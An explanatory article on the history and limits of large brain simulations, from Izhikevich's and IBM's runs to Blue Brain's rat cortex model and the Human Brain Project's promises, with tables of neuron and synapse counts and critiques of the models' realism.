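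In a typical modern version, when neuron number 5,000,000 fires, the program computes a seed from that number. The generator uses the seed to produce a list of, say, 10,000 target neurons, with a strength and a delay for each connection. The program delivers the spike to those targets and discards the list. The next time the neuron fires, the same seed produces the same list, so the wiring stays constant without being stored in memory. This method requires extra arithmetic at every spike.

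The method also rules out learning, because connection strengths that change have to be stored. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes a program that regenerates connections this way, but only for synapses whose strengths stay fixed. Izhikevich's run had the same limit. Gruber (2013), in *large brain simulations*, quotes the Neurosciences Institute's description of the human-size network, which had the anatomy of a smaller model "but no plasticity". Measured connections don't follow from a short formula, so the method can't reproduce a real connectome either, and the networks that are easiest to enlarge therefore contain the least information about any actual brain.

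This is why a neuron count is a weak milestone by itself. When synapses aren't stored in memory, the size of a network depends largely on how long the researcher is willing to wait, and Izhikevich waited seven weeks to simulate one second of activity. He observed alpha and gamma rhythms and groups of neurons switching between active and quiet states, but these are weak evidence of realism, as they were in IBM's cat-scale run.

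Izhikevich's account of the run on his website, as quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, ends with the question "Why did I do that?" The blogger was more interested in finding the smallest and simplest brain that shows intelligence. In 2008, Izhikevich and his colleague Gerald Edelman published a smaller but more detailed model, which Izhikevich cited in a 2009 lecture abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain*. The model had one million multicompartment neurons, 100,000 times fewer neurons than the 2005 network.

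### The runs since 2009

The last column of the table divides the number of synapses by the slowdown factor to give a rough estimate of how many synapses the same machine could have simulated in real time. The estimate depends on how often the neurons fired, so only large differences mean much.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Slowdown factor | Synapses ÷ slowdown |
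|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, Izhikevich, 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | Spiking neurons, fixed synapses | 4.3 million | 0.2 billion |
| 2012, IBM and Berkeley Lab, Sequoia | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | Abstract neurons of a planned chip | 1,542 | 89 billion |
| 2013, RIKEN and partners, K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | Point neurons | 2,400 | 4 billion |
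| 2024, Fudan University, GPU cluster | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | Point neurons | 120 | 400 billion |
| 2025, Jülich and Italian partners, Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | Point neurons | Graph only | – |
| 2025, Allen Institute and partners, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Multicompartment neurons | 32 | 0.8 billion |
| 2026, Sun Yat-sen University, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | Leaky integrate-and-fire, fixed synapses | Not stated | – |

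The oldest network has the most synapses and the lowest figure in the last column. The figure for Fudan's run is more than a thousand times higher, although its network had only a twentieth as many synapses.

IBM's network on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, had five times as many neurons as Izhikevich's. Modha (2012) described it in *1014* (the title means 10¹⁴, the number of synapses) as a simulation of a planned chip design called TrueNorth. The run used 2.084 billion of the design's small, identical cores, which works out to about 254 neurons and 65,700 synapses per core. The team grouped the cores into 77 regions, linked the regions in a pattern inspired by the macaque brain, and filled in the connections within each region at random.

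The DARPA programme that paid for the work had set targets of 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. IBM met the synapse target and exceeded the neuron target fiftyfold, mainly because its neurons had few connections each. Modha's announcement included a paragraph headed "Clarification", which began, "We have not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain." He explained that the team had removed biological detail to suit engineering goals. IBM used the simulator to check the chip's design, estimate its power consumption and develop applications for it. Modha's description of the simulation as "only 1542× slower" than real time is generous, since each simulated second took nearly 26 minutes, but that speed is tolerable for those purposes.

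Nine months later RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, announced the largest neuronal network simulation so far, although it had a three-hundredth of the neurons in IBM's network and a thirteenth of the synapses. The claim makes sense only if IBM's run belongs in a different category. Arguably it does, because RIKEN's network had about 6,000 synapses per neuron, which is realistic for cortex, and the program stored each one individually. Medical Xpress (2013) considered the neuron count less important than the 24 bytes of memory given to each synapse between excitatory neurons, because a simulator needs memory to record how synapses change. At 24 bytes each, the network's 10.4 trillion synapses would fill 250 terabytes. According to DV Hardware, the whole run used about a petabyte and took 40 minutes per simulated second on 82,944 processors.

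The K computer later simulated a human-scale cerebellum, running 578 times slower than real time, according to an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

Fudan's Digital Twin Brain was the first of these runs to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has with a slowdown factor in the low hundreds. Schons points out that the team achieved this partly by giving each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real neuron has. They inferred the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one author's brain. Such a scan shows roughly how strongly regions are linked, so the connections between individual neurons are guesses.

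Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, reported the newest run in September, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They too started from brain scans, dividing the brain into about 20,000 blocks and giving each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, with 16 billion for the cortex and 70 billion for the rest of the brain. They used a second type of scan, which tracks water diffusing along nerve fibres, to set the odds of a connection between any two blocks. Inside each block they placed a small circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and drew its connection strengths and delays from bell curves.

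The network has twice as many synapses as Fudan's. The computing part of the main loop took about 49 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity they simulated in that time, so the network's speed is unknown. They also revived Izhikevich's shortcut of regenerating synapses. In a test on under one percent of the brain's regions, this cut memory use to 21.8 percent of what a standard storage format needed.

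The mouse cortex run on Fugaku, the K computer's successor, has the fewest neurons in the table but by far the most detailed ones. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron was a tree of "hundreds of compartments". At 200 per neuron, the model would have had 1.8 billion compartments, slightly more than the number of neurons in the K run, and each compartment is a piece of membrane that needs several equations. Even so, the run took no more than 32 seconds per simulated second. Arkhipov said it is not uncommon for models this detailed, even much smaller ones, to run thousands of times slower than real time.

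### Machines that could hold a brain's worth of neurons

The table lists only networks that have been run. Neuromorphic machines often make the news instead for the maximum number of neurons their chips could hold.

SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, links a million small processor cores and was designed to simulate a billion neurons in real time. Its best-known brain model simulates the tissue under about one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons, less than a ten-thousandth of the target.

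When Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in December 2023, it gave the machine's planned speed rather than a neuron count. The university said DeepSouth would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, rivalling the human brain. A synaptic operation is one spike arriving at one synapse, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses would reach that rate if its neurons fired an average of 2.3 times a second. But estimates of the human total run up to 1,000 trillion synapses, and matching a brain of that size at the same firing rate would take ten DeepSouths. The university's claim describes the hardware's capacity and does not depend on anyone running a brain model on it.

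Intel's Hala Point can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Darwin Monkey, built in Hangzhou, can hold more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and its makers compared it to a macaque's brain. Intel's machine has about 110 synapses per neuron and the Chinese one about 50, while a neuron in the cortex has thousands. IBM's rat-scale network of 2007 had 442 billion synapses, more than either machine's announced capacity. Intel compared Hala Point's neuron capacity to an owl's brain but said the machine was not meant for neuroscience. That is fair, since these chips are attractive mainly for running other kinds of software quickly on little power.

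Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reported that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown that a spiking network could run on the centre's conventional supercomputer, JUPITER, "effectively matching" the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In the underlying paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran at most 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian machine. That is about a ninetieth of the neurons and a fortieth of the synapses in the news story.

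The cortex-scale figures are an extrapolation. Golosio and colleagues found that each GPU can build its share of a network independently, so they had four GPUs each build the share it would hold in a much larger network, and measured the memory and time this took. These dry runs are good evidence that a network of a given size would fit into memory. They can't show how fast it would run, because they included no spike traffic between chips, which is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. Whether 100 trillion synapses counts as "matching" the human cortex also depends on the estimate used. The paper equates 35 trillion synapses with about 10 percent of the human cortex, which would make 100 trillion less than a third.

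### IBM's forecast for 2019

On the day of the cat announcement, Modha also made a prediction. In 2019, he wrote, a supercomputer with 1 exaflop/s (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second) and 4 petabytes of memory might make "a near real-time human-scale simulation" possible. He meant the cortex, not the whole brain. The figures follow roughly from scaling up the cat-scale run, which covered 4.5 percent of a human cortex at 1/83 of real time on a machine with 0.5 petaflop/s and 144 terabytes:

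- memory: 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes, or 3.2 petabytes
- speed: 0.5 petaflop/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflop/s, or 0.92 exaflop/s

This calculation relies on the same assumption as the cat run, whose factor of 83 held only if neurons fired once a second. At 8 spikes per second, the average in Golosio and colleagues' test network, the same reasoning gives more than 7 exaflop/s.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 1 exaflop/s in May 2022, three years after Modha's date, which is a small error for a ten-year forecast. JUPITER matches his specification even more closely. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) gives its speed as 1 exaflop/s and its memory as 216 gigabytes on each of 23,536 chips, or about 5 petabytes.

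By September 2026, no team had reported a human-scale run at close to real time. Fudan's came closest, but it was 120 times slower than real time, and its network was too small. IBM estimated that the human cortex has 200 trillion synapses. Fudan's network had less than a quarter of that number, and LineShine's had half. The only run in the table to reach 200 trillion is Izhikevich's, from four years before the forecast.

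Modha wrote that such a simulation "may become possible", so he can't strictly have been wrong. As a practical forecast, his statement was good on the machines but poor on what they would run.

One reason is that exaflop/s measures arithmetic speed, while brain simulation is limited mainly by memory access and communication. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have a peak speed of 2.2 exaflop/s and more than 10 petabytes of memory, both over twice what Modha asked for, but the brain simulation sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1 percent of the peak. For each arriving spike, a processor has to fetch a synapse from an unpredictable place in memory and then do a very small sum with it, so it spends most of its time waiting. Communication between processors is also inefficient, because the average spike message Feng and colleagues measured was 357 bytes, while the network links need packets of 4,000 to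 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. Much of their work went into bundling small messages together. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing power does.

Other researchers made IBM's assumption long after 2009. R&D World reported that future exascale computers would let researchers simulate networks "on the scale of the human brain" for the first time, and named the K computer's planned successor as an example. That successor became Fugaku, and the Allen Institute's team used the whole machine for its mouse simulation.

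There may also be less demand for a human-scale run than forecasters assumed. In 2026, NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* showcased one brain project, CytoNet, an AI model that learns the brain's cellular structure from images of 21 post-mortem brains but doesn't simulate neural activity. Training it took under five days on 4,096 of JUPITER's chips.

### What the large runs taught neuroscientists

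For a long time, the large runs were too slow to answer many of neuroscientists' questions. *Constructing Neuronal Network Models in Massively Parallel Environments*, a 2017 paper about the same family of software that RIKEN used, acknowledges that brain-scale simulations were orders of magnitude too slow for studying learning, which takes minutes or hours. Simulating one hour of learning would have taken the entire K computer 100 days. At Fudan's speed it would take five days, which is expensive but conceivable.

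Speed is still an obstacle, but the LineShine network also can't learn, because its synapses are fixed. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules across a whole brain.

Their main result about brains is a pair of plots showing when 5,638 neurons fired, one for a normal brain and one for epilepsy. These neurons come from four blocks of the cortex and make up about one in 15 million of those simulated. Feng and colleagues describe the epileptic version as more irregular and clustered, but they do not compare either plot with patient recordings, and they acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and real brain scans. A much smaller simulation could have produced similar plots. To justify simulating all 86 billion neurons, the team would need to show an effect that disappears when most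 of them are removed.

There is some evidence that larger models show effects that smaller ones don't. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work and also led the K run, told *New Scientist* that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Tangermann. Knight and Nowotny cite evidence that some features of cortical activity appear only when a model includes several connected circuits, neuron by neuron. Their example is a model of the macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, which represents each of 32 visual areas by one square millimetre of tissue. This evidence supports building bigger models, up to a few million neurons. It is not known whether billions would add anything further, and Nowotny is doubtful, telling *New Scientist* that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations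 of the brain".

The macaque model has benefited more clearly from better computing than the human-scale ones. In 2018, simulating one second of its activity took about 12 minutes on a rack of an IBM supercomputer. Knight and Nowotny cut this to 8.4 minutes on a single GPU by regenerating the synapses instead of storing them, as Izhikevich had. Golosio and colleagues stored the synapses and needed about 15 seconds on 32 GPUs. At that speed, an hour of simulated activity takes 15 hours, so a laboratory can change the model and run it again the next day.

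## Blue Brain's detailed model of rat cortex

The teams behind the largest runs reached millions or billions of neurons by simplifying each one. The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne instead chose a piece of rat cortex smaller than a third of a cubic millimetre and tried to reproduce the shapes, ion channels and synapses of its cells. Markram told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part Two* that by 2020 a single Blue Brain neuron required about 20,000 differential equations. At that rate, a model of 31,000 neurons needs about 620 million equations. IBM's larger cat-scale network had 1.6 billion neurons, so the two models were closer in computing load than their neuron counts suggest.

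### The column as a first target

*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024), a historical review, describes the project's first goal as modelling a neocortical column, a millimetre-sized cylinder containing several tens of thousands of cells. The review calls the column an "elementary functional unit" that evolution has copied, with small variations, across the brain. If that is right, a good model of one column would be a large step towards a model of the whole cortex.

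In a 2009 lecture, Markram promised a human brain within ten years. He also described "ghost-like structures" in the simulated column, patterns of electrical activity that he said were "holding all the information about whatever stimulated it". *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021), a critical history of the project, quotes his description of these structures.

The full scientific account came six years later and was more restrained. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, called their tissue a "microcircuit" and their model a "first draft". They had modelled the area that handles touch from the hind limb, and they acknowledged that it has no anatomically defined columns. (The area for a rat's whiskers does have visible clusters of cells, one for each whisker.) They therefore had to choose a width themselves. They placed model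 cells in a cylinder and widened it until the tangle of dendrites, the branches that receive input, had almost stopped getting denser at the centre. This happened at a radius of 210 micrometres. With the measured height of the cortex and density of neurons, that gives

- volume: π × 0.21² × 2.08 millimetres ≈ 0.29 cubic millimetres
- neurons: 0.29 × 108,662 per cubic millimetre ≈ 31,000

### How the team built the tissue

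Researchers first used fine glass pipettes to record from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old rats and to fill the cells with a stain. Only 2,052 stained well enough for an expert to classify their shape, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off many branches, so software regrew the missing ends. It also made extra copies of each cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

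The team then sorted the cells into types. Seung explained in Scientific American that modellers need only a finite "parts list" if neurons of the same type behave alike, whereas measuring one neuron would reveal nothing about the next if every neuron were electrically unique. Markram and colleagues distinguished 55 types by shape and 11 by firing pattern, which occurred in 207 combinations.

The team spread up to 13 kinds of ion channel over the traced shape of a neuron to make the model cell fire like a real one. An optimisation program searched for the channel densities that best reproduced features of the recordings, such as the height and frequency of spikes. The team then copied those densities into other model cells of the same type, tested each one with stimuli not used in the fitting, and kept about 40 percent of the cells.

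Deciding how many cells to place in the volume was difficult because published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and all of them were too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again in six animals and found 108,662 neurons per cubic millimetre. They then placed 31,346 neurons, 87 percent of them excitatory, at suitable depths.

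No map of this tissue's wiring existed, so the team inferred the connections from the cells' shapes. Software found about 638 million places where an axon, a neuron's output fibre, came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. To match the measured number of synapses per connected pair and the measured spacing of synapses along the axon, it removed some of these contacts at random, then disconnected pairs of neurons joined by too few contacts, then disconnected more pairs at random. About 37 million synapses remained, joining some 8 million pairs of neurons.

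The 55 types allow 3,025 possible pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and the algorithm predicted that 1,941 of them form connections. Markram told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part One* that experimenters had mapped only about 20 in 40 years, so roughly 99 percent of these pairings are extrapolated from the other one percent.

The model also needed a strength for each synapse. The team started with published measurements, but the simulated responses were systematically too small. They blamed the measurements, because an electrode in the cell body registers current from distant branches poorly. They raised the strengths until the responses matched experiments, about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones. Two earlier studies had suggested errors of a similar size, so the correction is plausible. But the team still fitted the strengths to the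 responses, which qualifies the paper's prominent claim that the simulations reproduce experiments "without parameter tuning". Nobody had measured strengths for most pairings, so the team used averages for broad classes of synapse.

Finally, Blue Brain simulated the circuit on a supercomputer with an extended version of NEURON, a standard program for modeling multicompartment neurons. The simulation used a time step of 0.025 milliseconds.

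### Its share of a rat's brain

The model's share of a rat's neurons depends on whether one counts the whole brain or only the cortex. By a common estimate, an adult rat has about 200 million neurons, about 31 million of them in the cortex.

| Denominator | Neurons | The model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rat brain | 200 million | 0.016 percent, or 1 in 6,400 |
| Rat cortex | 31 million | 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000 |
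| Rat cortex, as IBM counted it in 2007 | 55 million | 0.057 percent, or 1 in 1,750 |

Two journalists could therefore publish figures that differ sixfold without either making an arithmetic error. Calling the model "a rat brain" would be wrong on any of these counts.

### Comparisons with real tissue

Markram and colleagues compared the model with many measurements at several stages, and the table lists the main comparisons. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's values and the experimental values rose and fell together perfectly.

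| Measurement | Used to build the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stained inhibitory cells at each depth | No | Correlation 0.65 |
| Total synapses in the volume, from electron microscopy | No | 184 million predicted, 182 million measured |
| Variability of synaptic responses from trial to trial | No | Correlation 0.8 |
| Size of responses, nine types of connection | Yes | Correlation 0.9 |
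| Size of responses, ten other types of connection | No | Correlation 0.6 |
| Activity in slices when calcium falls | No | Synchronised bursts gave way to irregular firing in both |
| Responses to moving one whisker, in anaesthetised rats | No | Similar timing, but too few cells reduced their firing |
| Repeating patterns of three spikes, in living rats | No | Present at one calcium level, absent at a lower one |
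| Cells that follow or ignore the activity around them | No | Both kinds present, with somewhat too many followers |
| Switching between two stable states, as in living cortex | No | Not reproduced |

In the two rows on response size, the correlation fell from 0.9 on the connections used for fitting to 0.6 on new ones, which shows why it matters to test a model on data not used to fit it. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation. This is respectable for predicted synapses, but the model is far from replicating the real ones.

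The close match on total synapses is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The model's own neurons form only 37 million of the 184 million synapses. The team obtained the rest by assuming 1.1 synapses per micrometre of dendrite and assigning all the unfilled places to fibres from outside the modelled tissue. The total therefore depends on dendrite length and the assumed spacing, and would have been the same if the algorithm had connected the wrong neurons to each other.

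The calcium experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper. Calcium in the fluid around neurons affects how readily synapses release their chemicals, and experimenters usually give brain slices about twice as much as a living brain has. In a simulated slice of about 140,000 neurons, this higher level produced synchronised bursts about once a second. When the team lowered the calcium, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team then recorded from real slices with a grid of 60 electrodes and saw the same change, as the simulation had predicted.

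When comparing the model with living animals, the team followed what it called a "zero tweak" strategy and left the model's parameters unchanged. But it chose the conditions, running every test near the calcium level at which the network switches from synchronised to irregular firing. For the three-spike patterns, this was 1.25 millimolar. The paper gives the level in a living brain as 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. The patterns vanished at 1.0 millimolar. Markram and colleagues think this shows that the cortex operates close to the switch. A sceptic could equally say that the model matched the data at the setting that worked best and failed at a more typical one.

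### Whether a column is a unit

Marder, a neuroscientist at Brandeis University known for her work on small circuits in crustaceans, heard Markram present the project in 2012. In *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, Marder (2021) recalls her objections. Brain columns do not work alone, she writes, because their neurons exchange signals with many other regions. She could not see what measurable output of an isolated column would show whether a model of it was producing anything sensible.

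The team's own figures support her. They estimated that neurons outside the simulated volume form 80 percent of the synapses within it. The simulations included fibres from the thalamus, which supply about one percent, but nothing corresponding to most of the other outside connections. The team injected a steady current into the neurons to make them more excitable. The boundary also affected the results. When the team tested how well neurons could distinguish two nearby stimuli, those on one side of the microcircuit did better than those on the other. The difference shrank markedly when the team surrounded the microcircuit with six more.

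Markram and colleagues nevertheless offered evidence that the volume they simulated was a natural unit. They built networks of different sizes and found that larger networks switched firing patterns at lower calcium levels, but that this threshold levelled off at about the size of their microcircuit. They concluded that a network of this size was "the minimum functional unit required for neocortical information processing".

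The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that smaller pieces of this model behave differently, which helps in choosing how much tissue to simulate. But the team had set the width by the reach of the dendrites and inferred the connections from the reach of the branches, so some agreement between the two sizes was likely from the start. The result also concerns spontaneous firing and provides little evidence about information processing. A cortex without columns could also have a minimum useful size for simulation.

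### The inferred wiring

The 2015 algorithm was more selective than the chance rule that Seung had criticised. It removed whole connections that had too few contacts, which left fewer connected pairs with more synapses each. Electron microscopists had just found more synapses per connected pair than simple chance would predict. Markram's team applied the same analysis to their model and got comparable results.

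This answers part of Seung's objection by showing that the model has roughly the right statistics. It doesn't show that the model connects the right neurons, because two networks can have the same average number of synapses per pair and still differ in which neurons connect. Markram remained confident in 2020, telling Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part Three* that most connectivity comes from "statistical accidents between the branches of neurons", with very few exceptions.

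Later users of the project's models have been less sure that one version is enough. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (2025) describes simulations of the brain waves that follow a touch to a whisker. The researchers ran them on two versions of a later Blue Brain circuit, the original and one with rewired cortical connections. This is sensible because a result that appears in both versions is less likely to depend on a wrong guess about the wiring.

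### Many parameter sets, one rhythm

Marder's other objection came from her own research on a small crustacean circuit that generates the pyloric rhythm, a regular sequence of bursts. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two models of this circuit that produce the same rhythm with completely different ion-channel and synapse properties. Recordings from real animals confirmed that individuals with different underlying properties also produce the same rhythm. Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of many different structures to produce the same output.

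Degeneracy, in which different parameters produce similar activity, weakens any argument that a detailed model must be right because its activity looks right. It also arises within single cells. In *The physiological variability of channel density in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, researchers took the ten best models from each run of an optimisation program similar in purpose to Blue Brain's. The ten models from a run had the same cell shape and reproduced the recorded firing well, but their ion channel densities differed. A team that copies one such model into every cell of a type is therefore choosing channel densities that the recordings do not determine.

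Averaging makes the problem worse. A hypothetical neuron fires normally only when two of its conductances multiply to 12. In one animal they are 2 and 6, in another they are 6 and 2, and both neurons work. The averages are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a model built from them would misfire even though every measurement was correct. In 2012, Marder understood Markram's plan as building the model from mean data in this way. She thought he showed deep respect for the richness of biology in his workflow but then lost that richness by averaging.

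By 2015 the team was drawing the properties of individual synapses from measured distributions and had built separate circuits using cell densities and layer heights from five different rats. But it still used one fitted set of channel densities for each cell type, copied across many cells.

Markram's general reply is that critics confuse his models with abstract ones. He told Mackenzie that a parameter taken from a measurement isn't free, and that in biology every parameter is constrained by virtually every other, so none can take an arbitrary value. The first point is a fair answer to the charge that a model with enough parameters can fit anything. The second supports his critics, because if the parameters in one brain have to suit each other, values collected from many different brains may not work together. Bernard (2021), in *The Beauty and the Beast*, reports that neuroscientists he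 had invited to comment on a documentary about the project shared this worry. They thought that with parameters from different animals, and important ones missing, the chance of building a working brain would be close to zero.

Viktor Jirsa, who led part of the Human Brain Project, was more optimistic. In *Say What Was Not Said* (2021), he accepts that degeneracy rules out a single best set of parameters but considers it "not a showstopper". Healthy brains also vary within a range. He thinks modellers should look for that whole range, which might also explain why brains can tolerate injury. This is a good research programme, but it requires building many versions of a circuit with different parameters and checking which conclusions still hold.

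Researchers can also tell degenerate models apart by disturbing them. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes circuits that behave almost identically under normal conditions but respond very differently when disturbed. At extreme temperatures, for example, the pyloric rhythm breaks down in different ways in different animals. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* (2026) similarly describes model neurons whose firing can match at one potassium level and diverge at another. A model that still matches the real circuit after a disturbance has therefore passed a harder test than one that matches only at rest. Blue Brain's calcium experiment was this kind of test, which is another reason to give it more weight than the other comparisons.

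### What hypothesis the model tested

Frégnac, a neuroscientist at France's national research centre CNRS, made the broadest criticism. He thinks brain projects that gather data first and look for a theory later risk wasting time and money. In physics, he writes, theorists help design large instruments before anyone collects data, so that the results can test their predictions. Markram argued that a sufficiently realistic model would work without any tuning towards a goal. Marder called this "magical thinking" that depended on having no well-defined behaviour to reproduce.

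Markram answered that the model is itself the hypothesis. He told Mackenzie that the team builds an algorithm from some of the data and tests it on the rest. If the algorithm fails, he said, either the data or the theory is wrong, and the team has learned something.

In the 2015 paper, the team corrected the cell count in the way Markram describes. The synapse data implied that published cell densities were too low, so the team counted again, and the new measurement agreed. The simulated responses were also wrong, but the team changed the synaptic strengths until the model fitted, without measuring them again. Both corrections may be right, but only the first was tested against a new measurement that could have shown the model was wrong.

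In a commentary published with the paper, Christof Koch and Michael Buice of the Allen Institute argued that much of the model's fine detail is probably irrelevant to some of its key predictions, according to Frégnac's summary. Parameters that control the network's excitability came from much simpler descriptions of how synapses release neurotransmitters. Koch and Buice recommended adding a mechanism only if a trained observer could detect its effect on a particular set of measurements.

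This applies even to the calcium result. The team already knew from experiments how calcium affects different kinds of synapse, and put those effects into the model. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 millimolar shifted the balance about 3.5-fold from excitation towards inhibition. A network of point neurons with the same synapse rules might have made the same switch. If so, the prediction was correct but provided no evidence that the 55 shapes and 13 kinds of channel were necessary. Running the detailed and simplified versions side by side would test this, much as Sejnowski had suggested to Markram and Modha in 2010.

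The project's collaborators later worked with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to build Neuron_Reduce, a tool that makes such comparisons easier. Markram told Mackenzie that it simplifies a detailed model neuron while preserving the relation between its inputs and outputs. The tool can be read as support for either side, because much of the detail is unnecessary for predicting when a cell will fire, but researchers need the detailed model to find out which parts they can remove.

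### Larger models and the end of the project

After 2015 the team applied its method to larger volumes of brain tissue, and in 2018 it released an atlas of the cells in the whole mouse brain. Markram told Mackenzie that by 2020 the team had also predicted 88 billion synapses among the roughly 11 million neurons of the mouse's neocortex, and had found a way to grow artificial neuron shapes so that it no longer needed to trace every cell. He expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, and the human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap.

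The largest rat model covers most of the cortex that handles touch, except the whisker area. It has about 4.2 million neurons, which is 134 times as many as the 2015 version and about 2 percent of the neurons in a rat's brain. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes its activity. Both papers appeared in the journal *eLife* in January 2026, more than a year after the project closed.

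Blue Brain ended in December 2024, after nearly twenty years of funding from the Swiss government. EPFL, the university that hosted the project, says on its page *Blue Brain Project* that the mission "was completed after developing all the main algorithms" for building faithful digital copies of the brain. It lists nine algorithms, from setting the dimensions of each brain region to simulating the whole mouse brain.

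Whether that counts as completion depends on which earlier goal one uses. The project largely met the first, a detailed model of a small piece of cortex, in 2015. The simulated human brain that Markram promised in 2009 doesn't exist. The whole mouse brain is harder to judge. EPFL still gives the project's aim as building the first detailed reconstructions and simulations of it, but the closing statement claims the algorithms for doing so and gives no neuron count, running speed or comparison with a living mouse. The method for assembling a brain is a real product, but nobody can call its copies "biologically faithful" until someone has tested one.

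Markram could reply that he had described the project this way for years. According to Frégnac, he told *Science* in 2011 that the team was building not just a model but "a facility to build brain models". He also told Mackenzie that his public promises were closer to "vision statements", and that independent scientists regularly checked the project against more specific milestones in its grants. On that basis, the closing statement reasonably describes what the project built, but in the 2009 lecture Markram had promised his audience a brain.

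The data and software may outlast the argument about the mission. *The neocortical microcircuit collaboration portal* (Ramaswamy, Courcol and colleagues, 2015) presented a public site for the 2015 model on the day the main paper appeared. The site provides the experimental data, the predicted wiring and models of individual neurons. By Markram's count, it had more than 26,000 users by 2020. Another site, Channelpedia, has over a million recordings from one family of potassium channels. Bernard, who had doubted the project's approach from the start, named this curated data as one of its clear results.

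Scientists have also continued to run experiments on the models. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (2017) searched the 2015 circuit for groups of neurons that are all connected to one another, and compared the circuit with random networks of the same size and density. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* used the same 31,346 neurons to study how such structure affects firing. However, much of this work came from the project or its partners, and the second study ran on Blue Brain's own supercomputer. Since 2025, an independent foundation has offered virtual laboratories where other researchers can build and simulate circuits without a supercomputer.

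## The ten-year promise and the reviews of the Human Brain Project

In 2009 Henry Markram told an audience at TEDGlobal, a conference of short public lectures, that he would build a digital version of the human brain within ten years. More than 1.5 million people had watched the recording by 2021, according to Frégnac. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a promised budget of about a billion euros. Markram had founded the project and directed it at first.

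The promise had a clear deadline, 2019, but it is less clear what would have counted as a digital brain. If any network with as many neurons as a human brain qualifies, Izhikevich had already run one in 2005. Nobody has come close to a model that reproduces a real brain's wiring and behaviour. Markram presumably meant something nearer this more demanding standard, because later in the year he made the promise, he dismissed IBM's cat-scale network for leaving out almost all of the biology. By that standard the forecast was wrong. Markram told Mackenzie in 2020 that his team had not yet completed a digital brain.

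### From the lecture to the grant

Markram's case for the project rested partly on medicine. In 2009 he pointed out that two billion people have some kind of mental disorder, according to Marketplace's *After a decade the EU draws the curtains*. But the money came from a computing budget. The European Commission wanted to fund a few very large research projects, called flagships, that might strengthen European industry, and each candidate could ask for up to a billion euros. In 2013 it chose two, the Human Brain Project and a programme on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

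According to Frégnac, the competition changed the pitch. In the final stage, Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier, a founder of European research on neuromorphic chips, strengthened the computing side of the bid. Questions about mind and consciousness became less prominent, and the bid offered new treatments and "revolutionary new computing technologies" alongside insight into what makes us human. Frégnac blames the size of the prize for the over-promising that followed. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project, doubts that it would have won without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Markram is proud of where the money came from, because it would not otherwise have gone to neuroscience.

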